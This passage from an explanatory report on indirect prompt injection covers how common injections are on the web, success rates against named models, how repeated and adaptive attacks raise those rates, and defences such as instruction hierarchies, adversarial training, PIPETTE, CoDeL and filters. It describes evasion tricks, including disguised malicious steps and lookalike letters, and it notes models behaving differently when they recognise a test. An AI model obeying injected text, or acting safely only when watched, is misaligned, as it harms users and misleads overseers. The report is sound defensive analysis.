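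Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections. Of the pages with an archived copy, 66% already had an injection a year earlier, 77% six months earlier and 93% three months earlier. This is good evidence that injections tend to stay up for a long time, but it doesn't show that they became more common. The sample leaves out every page whose owner removed an injection before October 2025, so the percentages would rise in this way even if the total number of injections on the web had stayed the same.

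The largest increase with a named source comes from the security company Check Point, which reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. This is more informative than Google's figure because it gives a share, implying about 0.2% in March. Check Point infers from this that indirect injection is rising, since attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be longer, but it did not count indirect injections themselves.

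A share near 1% is also very sensitive to false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200, half of the prompts in that 1% are not attacks. When people checked the phrase matches from the Common Crawl search, they found that more than half were harmless. A change to the detector, or a few new customers who test their own systems, could also produce a jump within two months. The fivefold rise may be real, but outsiders can't check it without the number of prompts and the detector's error rate.

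Check Point's 1% is a share of what people and software send to models, so it also shouldn't be compared with the 8 pages per million on the web, which is a share of archived pages. Neither figure measures the share of agents that attackers have hijacked.

Some popular statistics have even less support. The widely repeated claim that prompt injection attacks rose by 340% can't be traced to any published data. An increase from 5 attacks to 22 would be a 340% rise, and so would one from 5,000 to 22,000. Readers have good reason to ignore the figure unless they know who counted, what they counted and over what period. Its appearance on many websites doesn't make it more credible, because they may all be copying one another.

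### What the searches miss

Searches of the public web don't cover private email, which is where an attacker would reach the assistant in the tax-document example. Injections do arrive by email, and Check Point Research described phishing campaigns whose emails contained invisible text meant to get them past AI-powered spam filters. Nobody outside the email providers can count how many such messages people receive.

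Social media is mostly missing as well, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying. Google acknowledges this and has deferred social media to a separate study. The Atlas takeover that Zenity demonstrated began with a comment on X, so a search of Common Crawl would probably not have found it. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that appear to be AI agents, leaving a clean page in the archive.

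Searching for known phrases also finds the crudest injections most easily. Khodayari and colleagues' method can miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English, and text inside images. It would also miss most attempts to tamper with a task, such as a buyer's false statement about the refund they are owed, because these needn't contain an instruction. The scammers behind the military-glasses page split up words and replaced letters with lookalikes, apparently to get past phrase searches.

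This weakens Google's conclusion that the injections on the web are unsophisticated, because a search for well-known phrases would find mostly unsophisticated injections even if better ones were common. The conclusion is probably still right for most injections on the web, since pranks and complaints about scrapers are easy to write and the people who write them don't need to hide them from researchers. It is much less reliable for the small number of attackers who do need to hide their injections.

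Successful attacks are the hardest to count. A web search can find planted text, but not what happened when an agent read it. The evidence that an attack succeeded is in the victim's own accounts, where a hijacked agent's actions look like its owner's, and an attacker can tell the agent not to mention them. A company that discovers an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Khodayari and colleagues rightly call their count a lower bound on injections, and no comparable figure exists for successful attacks.

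The companies that publish these cases also sell protection against prompt injection, so they have a reason to make the threat sound serious. Their examples are still useful because other researchers can look at the same pages, but their percentages are harder to check.

### More agents to attack

The risk depends on how many agents read the web as well as how many injections are on it. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft planned to build agents into Windows, with a full rollout in late 2026. Nvidia had announced a chip for running agents on Windows computers, which Dell, HP, Lenovo and other manufacturers were to sell from that autumn. These plans would soon put agents on the computers of many people who never chose to install one.

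Check Point Research also found that organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without approval, so a security team may not know which of its colleagues' tools read outside content.

As a rough calculation, suppose 10 million agents each open ten random pages a day. At 8 pages per million, they would come across about 800 pages with injections every day. Most of the injections would be requests for gibberish or bans on copying, but about eight pages would contain a destructive command. If agents obeyed as often as the models did in the summary trials, one would follow such a command about once a week, and it would do damage only if the agent had permission to run it. The risk to each user is tiny, but the total number of incidents would grow in proportion to the number of agents, even if nobody wrote another injection.

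The calculation leaves out how attackers will respond to having more targets. Agents can now do more that is worth hijacking, and attackers can automate more of their own work, so Google expects indirect injection to become more common and more sophisticated. The October 2025 snapshot was taken about a year before agents were due to become part of Windows, so a criminal who planted a payment request then probably had fewer agents to catch. Repeating the search on a snapshot from late 2026 and publishing the counts would be a simple way to find out whether criminals have responded.

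## How often do injections succeed against current AI systems?

Whether an injection succeeds depends on the model, the agent's task, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. Published success rates against Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, range from zero to 10%. These rates come from different tests, so the spread doesn't necessarily mean that any of the testers made a mistake.

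### How a test works

AgentDojo, from 2024, is a common benchmark for prompt injection, with a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare models. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo's simulated bank, which has customer accounts, past transactions and tools for the agent to call.

Each run begins with a user task, such as checking what the customer spent last month. The researchers also choose a goal for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and write it into something the agent will read during the task, such as the note on a transaction. After the agent finishes, the researchers score separately whether it did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

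A security score alone would be misleading, because an agent that refused to read transaction notes would resist every attack hidden in them but be of little use to the customer. A hijacked agent can also complete both the attacker's task and the customer's. If it sends the money and then answers the customer's question, the customer has less reason to suspect anything.

Zhu and colleagues combined 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and ran each of the 144 pairs with four styles of attack, for 576 runs per model. They tested nine open-weight models, all small by current standards. Attacks succeeded in 82% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, while usefulness scores ranged from 25% to 62.5%. Qwen-2.5-14B, which had the highest usefulness score, followed the attacker in 97% of runs and expressed no hesitation in about two thirds of those.

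The scoring is fairly reliable. In the task-tampering benchmark described earlier, Zhang and colleagues decided in advance what would count as harm, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and looked for it in the agent's actions. A program checked amounts and recipients, and a model judged free text. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the automatic scores 97.2% of the time.

A benchmark gives the attacker a large advantage because the agent is guaranteed to read the planted text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for and can't make sure that the agent reaches the decision the attack targets. They therefore paired every attack with a task that would reach that decision. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. That is the chance of success once the agent is reading the planted text during a suitable task,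 and it doesn't account for the difficulty of getting that far, which a stranger emailing somebody's assistant would also face.

### Results for the leading models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers some of the newest models. The company, which sells AI security, took long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, from an existing benchmark. It added injections based on attacks its own researchers had found. The attackers' goals include stealing data, holding files to ransom and changing systems without permission.

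With five tries per case, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The average success rate across the 21 models in the original test was 34.9%, and the highest was 91.4%, against Grok 4.5.

The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could be chance, since their margins of error are 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. The company has a commercial reason to find attacks that work, so its test is demanding but not necessarily typical.

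Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result for one is a reasonable guide to the other. But Fable has extra cybersecurity safeguards that could have stopped some of the ransom attacks.

Developers' own tests mostly give lower figures. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest improvements over its predecessor were in resisting injections during coding, browsing and computer use (operating a desktop much as a person would). The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser-agent test scenarios.

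Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that failed in 2.3% of such scenarios would pass all 129 about one time in 20. The result also covers only the attacks that Anthropic thought to include.

On an indirect injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The figures for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. These two are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap of a few tenths of a point on this benchmark probably means very little.

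Anthropic's later models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. It also reports that Opus 5.5 was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

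OpenAI distinguishes direct from indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the email assistant.

The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. If the tests stayed the same, the success rate fell from one generation to the next by about a quarter for indirect attacks and by four fifths for direct ones.

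### What happens after many tries

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This formula gave the earlier result that a 1% success rate becomes 63% after 100 tries. An attacker would need 24 tries to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, and 693 tries at a rate of 0.1%.

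Real tries aren't independent, however. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the success rate was 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder. If tries were independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten, which is close to the measured rate, and to 99% after 100, which is far too high.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula gives 63% after 100 tries. But 100 tries have an 87% chance of succeeding in the vulnerable half and no chance in the rest, so the true figure across all scenarios is 43%. Any variation between scenarios makes the result lower than the formula predicts, because extra tries add nothing where the attack can't work.

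Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one injection failed can write a better one, so the tenth try may have a higher chance of success than the first. In the published results, the variation between scenarios has the larger effect. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a desktop without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, whereas the formula reaches that level by the eighth.

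The average understates the risk from attackers who can choose whom to attack and through which product. It includes scenarios that these attackers would abandon after a few failures to look for the vulnerable half. With safeguards on, the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

The attacker can often make the failed attempts in private, too. Anyone can open an account with a popular assistant, send test injections to their own mailbox and keep revising until one works. The victim's company then sees only one email, with no earlier failures to notice. This works best when the victim uses the same model with similar settings, which is likely with a mass-market product and less likely with an agent a company built for itself.

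### Attackers who adapt

For years, developers usually tested defences against a fixed list of known injections. A defence can do very well on this test by learning to recognise the injections on the list, but an attacker who knows about the defence will write different ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, showed how large the difference can be. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or revised against the particular defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

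The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed an attack, observed the defended system's response, scored the result and used the score to write the next proposal. One version used the model's internal calculations to find helpful changes of wording. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked, and a third kept the most successful attempts and had a model write variations on them. The researchers also held a contest with prize money, in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

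The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and the human attackers beat every defence they faced. The developers had originally tested their defences against old attacks, and the defences had not become weaker since then.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to today's leading models. The group tested particular defences, often on models much weaker than current ones, and gave its attackers many attempts and sometimes access to a model's internals. A criminal attacking a commercial assistant has fewer of these advantages. But the study is strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a nearly worthless guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The same caution applies to the injections on real web pages discussed earlier, which fooled models in only 1.6% of trials, because most of the people who wrote them weren't trying very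 hard.

Some developers now include adaptive attackers in their own tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, which would make the model very hard to attack. It could also be the share of all attempts that worked, in which case 56% of scenarios would have had at least one success if attempts were independent.

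The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's skill. In February, according to VentureBeat's figures, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 coding attacks without safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 has an attack success rate of 2.09% in coding. It seems more likely that Anthropic's attacks had improved than that the newer model was worse. If so, the earlier zero partly reflected the attacker's limits.

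### Which results can be compared

Two models can be compared directly when they face the same attacks in the same setting with the same number of tries. Most other comparisons are unreliable, as the results for just two models show.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 tries | 2.0% |
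| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor's office tasks, 5 tries | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's connector test, June | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's function-call test, June | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, August | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor's office tasks, 5 tries | 33.3% |

The number of tries explains only part of these differences. If each of five independent tries had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one would succeed 17.5% of the time, about half the rate PromptArmor measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of tries can't explain the difference for Opus 5, because PromptArmor's attackers succeeded more often than Gray Swan's with a third as many tries. The rest must come from differences in the attacks and the tasks. Long office tasks give an agent more to read and more tools to misuse, and PromptArmor set out to collect attacks that work on recent models.

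Scores can vary by setting even within one company's report. In OpenAI's June figures, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on connectors, which link a model to services such as a mailbox, but 0.910 out of 1 on function calls, in which a model uses tools that a developer has defined. The security company NeuralTrust highlights both figures and considers function calls more important because agents do most of their work through them. A company choosing a model should look for the score in the setting it plans to use, because an average over several settings can hide a low score in that one.

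Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested several Claude models with a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview. Against Mythos Preview, the success rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts.

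That is a large improvement within a few months, and because all three models were tested on the same benchmark, it's the best evidence here that resistance can improve quickly. But now that the best model scores almost zero, the benchmark can no longer show whether its successor is better. The 2.6% for Mythos 5 after 15 tries comes from a different benchmark, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 is less resistant than earlier models.

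Testers can investigate why results differ by changing one variable at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that combines isolated variables with adaptive attacks. For example, if testers kept the model and the injection the same and changed only the tool that delivered the injection, they could measure how much the tool matters. A leaderboard can't isolate causes this way because the models it compares differ in many ways at once.

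Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked at the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens but says little about how it changes the model's behaviour.

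Those audits looked for misaligned behaviour in general, so the 43% doesn't apply to injection tests. The problem might be smaller in those tests, because a model should notice suspicious messages whether they come from a tester or a thief. It would be serious if a model became careful because it noticed something found only in tests, such as a bank with implausible customers, since a real mailbox wouldn't contain that clue.

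### Are more capable models safer?

The least vulnerable models in PromptArmor's test are also among the most capable, whereas in 2022 the more capable GPT-3 models were easier to attack. But a comparison of older and newer models from the same developers shows that capability alone doesn't explain the results.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
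| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

xAI's and OpenAI's models clearly improved. The changes for Alibaba and Z.ai are within the margins of error, and Moonshot's newer model did worse by more than chance would easily explain. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had exactly the same rate as Opus 5, which came out months earlier.

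Larger models are not consistently harder to hijack than smaller ones. TechRepublic reports that indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, than against the cheaper Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the hijack rate was 96% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 82% for the 14-billion-parameter one. But in the older Qwen-2.5 series, the rate was about 97% for both the 14-billion and 32-billion versions.

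The most likely explanation is that resistance depends heavily on how much effort a developer puts into it. Greater capability may help a model notice that a request makes no sense for its task, but it can also help the attacker, as it may have done with GPT-3. The leading American developers have both the strongest models and large teams working on injection, so we can't tell from their results which matters more. Moonshot's results are more informative because they show that a developer's newer model isn't necessarily more resistant.

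A lower success rate for injections doesn't guarantee lower risk, because people give better models more to do. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in PromptArmor's test is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a company responds by giving its agent access to its bank account as well as its mailbox, the company could still lose more money to injections than before.

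## Can models be trained to resist, or filters catch what they miss?

Developers can try to make an agent resist injections by changing the model or by checking its inputs and outputs. Both approaches have greatly reduced attack success rates in tests, but some defences do so partly by making the agent abandon its task.

### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to add changes how the software presents a document to the model. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, makes untrusted content look different from everything else in the context window, for example by wrapping it in delimiters. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user. Neither method involves further training, so both rely on what the model already learned about delimiters and the order of text.

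*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested sandwiching and spotlighting on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using five kinds of prewritten injection and tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Without a defence, 33.3% of attacks succeeded. Sandwiching reduced this to 17.1%, and spotlighting only to 29.1%. Spotlighting made almost no difference (45.7% against 46.2%) when the injection imitated the markers that separate one speaker from another. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that, inside models, the style of a passage mattered far more than the markers around it. When Zhu and colleagues added sandwiching to Qwen3-14B in their simulated bank, the hijack rate rose by about one percentage point from 82%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the defence clearly didn't help.

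Structured queries combine marking with training. In StruQ, the best-known version, the software puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of a fixed format. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injection and the correct response ignores it. The name recalls the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection, but a StruQ model has only learned a habit of ignoring commands in the data.

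### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system prompt, user and tool output described earlier. Developers train models to follow it using examples in which these sources conflict. SecAlign instead trains a model on pairs of responses to the same injected text, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the attacker, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

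Ranking instructions by source fails if the model mistakes the source, which Ye and colleagues found happens often. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has the hierarchy built in, yet prewritten injections succeeded 47.3% of the time in tests by He and colleagues. Meta-SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, cut the same attacks' success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 13.5% to 0.8%. But when an automated attacker could revise its text up to 248 times per task, it succeeded in five of 40 tasks, compared with seven when the model lacked this training.

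StruQ and SecAlign train models on injections that people wrote or built from templates. *SecPO* (2026) concludes that Meta-SecAlign learns to resist weak attacks but struggles with strong adaptive ones. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) showed that small changes to an attack can make it succeed more often. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo injections by hand so that the malicious step looked like part of the normal work and came a few steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the tool and the position of the text the same. Successful attacks against Meta-SecAlign rose from three to ten.

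### Letting an AI attacker write the examples

If people can't write enough varied injections, a model might be able to. OpenAI trained its automated attacker for Atlas, the one behind the resignation email, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. It rewarded the attacker for injections that worked. The attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to users, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

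The attacker found injections that steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent mainly on the attacks that still work, and in December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a version retrained this way. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger version in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. The attacker, GPT-Red, is allowed to change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, much as a real attacker might control one web page. It is rewarded when the attack succeeds, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new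 ones. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9% of attacks with forged reasoning, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios kept out of training, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. That result is impressive, but it measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples. On sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. PromptArmor's attackers, who had no part in the training, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a third of their office tasks.

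In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Adding more defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

### PIPETTE and the problem of repeated attacks

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether an attack tool that finds more working injections also provides better training material. They ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Both use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282, although its settings gave it twice as many attempts.

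The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks using three methods that neither copy had been trained on. One method used prewritten text, and the other two revised their injections over up to about 250 tries per task. Under whichever method worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions in 19 of the 40 tasks, while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's did so in 11.

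He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recordings of correct behaviour. They also tested a third collection, from their own tool. The table gives the number of tasks out of 40 in which the attacker succeeded.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
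| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only one of the gaps is larger than two tasks. Even if two models were equally resistant, a gap of eight or more tasks would appear about one time in 12, treating their results as independent. The two Llama rows are also weak evidence about the effect of size, because PISmith's collection for that model was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's. Developers can't assume that a larger collection gives a better defence, but these results don't show that more attacks make a model worse. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of all, at 8,299 attacks, and gave the best defence.

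The suggested cause is that once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn rewards by repeating the trick on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied the measure by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. The defender may then train on thousands of injections that use only a few tricks. Zorz (2026) concludes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a vendor who boasts of testing against thousands of successful attacks may have tested against the same one many times.

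To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each working injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained injections from an attack the tools had never seen. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. No person checked the scores, and the researchers don't rule out other causes.

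*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reported, in June, that training on RL-Hammer's injections helped against those injections but not against unfamiliar strategies, and that the examples clustered around two templates. Because that study used the same tool and model, it is less independent support than OpenAI's trouble with a single defender.

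### How PIPETTE works, and how well

PIPETTE changes both the attack and the training. A working injection earns its attacker an extra reward of

s × (1 − e),

where s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed, and e is the score for how fully the current list of strategies explains it. An old trick in new words has an e close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. Gibberish may be original, but it earns nothing because s is 0. PIPETTE rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops paying too.

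Before it acts, the defending agent learns to write out whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on individual tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole run, so an agent that ignored the injection but quit early gets the same zero as one that obeyed the attacker. PIPETTE compares how likely each token would be if the agent were instructed to ignore the injection or to obey it, and favours tokens that fit the instruction to ignore it.

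The table shows the results before and after the full procedure. The adaptive column uses the stronger of the two methods that revise their injections.

| Model | Prewritten attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks, tasks out of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | not tested | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 7 → 1 | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3% → 2.2% | 37 → 4 | 50.5% → 49.5% |
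| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 28 → 2 | 93.8% → 92.8% |

The drop from 37 tasks to four is far too large to be luck. The remaining risk is much less certain, because with four successful attacks in 40 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The rate also doesn't describe ordinary tasks. He and colleagues chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B.

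In other ways the test favoured the defence. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, while a determined person would study the two checks and write text to pass them. The practice tasks differed from the test tasks but shared some tools and attacker goals with them. None of the defended models had more than 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much PIPETTE would add to a leading commercial model that already has extensive training against injection.

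### CoDeL: attacking the retrained model again

PIPETTE collects attacks on the original model and then trains once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training. CoDeL, which Yang and colleagues proposed in September, alternates between collecting attacks and training. In each round, a search program looks for injections that still work against the current defender, and the defender trains on them. The search favours attacks in which the agent carries on normally for several steps before it misbehaves, like the disguised injections that beat Meta-SecAlign.

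Across three benchmarks, CoDeL cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. Agents under attack completed 83.1% of their users' tasks, compared with 60.2% for the best rival method. PIPETTE and CoDeL haven't faced the same test, so these figures don't show which is better. CoDeL's design seems better suited to a defender that keeps changing, but it relies on a separate, powerful model to write its attacks, whereas PIPETTE's attacker starts as a copy of the model it attacks. Repeated attacks also take a lot of computation. *SecPO* points out that finding an injection means searching through combinations of words, which is much harder than making the small pixel changes that researchers use to attack image classifiers.

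### Filters that read the input

A company that can't retrain its model can put a filter in front of it. One such filter, an input classifier, is usually a small model that scores each document or tool output before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the text or stops the task.

A classifier learns to recognise text that resembles its training examples, but those examples may not look much like what an agent reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on the output of agents' tools. One, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a harmless message confirming a password change. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA.

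The best classifier in the study, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on text laid out like an agent's inputs. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and all of those in a second agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms. On BIPIA it caught only 37.7%. All these injections were prewritten, so the rates are weak evidence of how well it would catch adaptive attacks.

### Ten thousand false alarms for ten catches

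Even a classifier with excellent scores can raise too many false alarms to be practical when injections are rare. Suppose that 10 documents in a million contain an injection, close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, and that a filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will catch about 10 injections (0.99 × 10) and flag about 10,000 harmless documents (0.01 × 999,990), so only about one in 1,000 flagged documents will contain an injection.

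In general, if a share p of documents contain injections, and the filter flags a share c of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When injections are very rare, a filter's false alarm rate matters far more than its catch rate. A perfect catch rate would add only a tenth of an injection to the total caught. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 100,000, and confirming a rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of harmless test documents. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs in Liu's two agent benchmarks, but a filter with that record could still raise 1,600 false alarms per million harmless documents.

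The same filter would be useful where attacks are common. If one message in ten were hostile, about 92% of its alarms would be real. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar calculated drop for an actual classifier. If a tenth of the inputs were injections, 89% of its alarms would be real, but at one injection per 1,000 inputs, only 7% would be.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles it. A person spending a minute on each of 10,000 alarms would need about 167 hours, and would probably start approving them unread long before finishing. If the software drops flagged documents instead, a 1% false-alarm rate gives a task that requires reading 20 documents an 18% chance of losing at least one. Adding filters increases false alarms. On 1,000 real workplace emails, the individual filters in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) wrongly flagged up to 5.7%, and together they flagged 10%.

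### Checking the action against the request

Another kind of filter checks whether the user's request explains each action the agent proposes. If the user asked for a summary of an email and the agent proposes forwarding tax documents, the mismatch is obvious even if the email looked innocent. Task Shield makes this comparison directly. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent proposes the same action anyway, the action probably came from a document the agent read.

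In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, MELON reduced the success rate of prewritten attacks from 33.3% to 3.9%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9% to 54.6%, and it takes more time because it runs the agent twice.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to block injected instructions without stopping the agent's task. The system replays the agent's next step with a cleaned version of the suspicious text, without carrying it out. If the proposed action changes, the original action depended on something in that text. The system then removes the instructions, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the main AgentDojo tests, and false-alarm rates were between 2% and 5%.

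These checks work best when the request is narrow, because following instructions in an email can fall within a broad request. A check may also miss an attack that changes only the details of a permitted action, as with the inflated refund.

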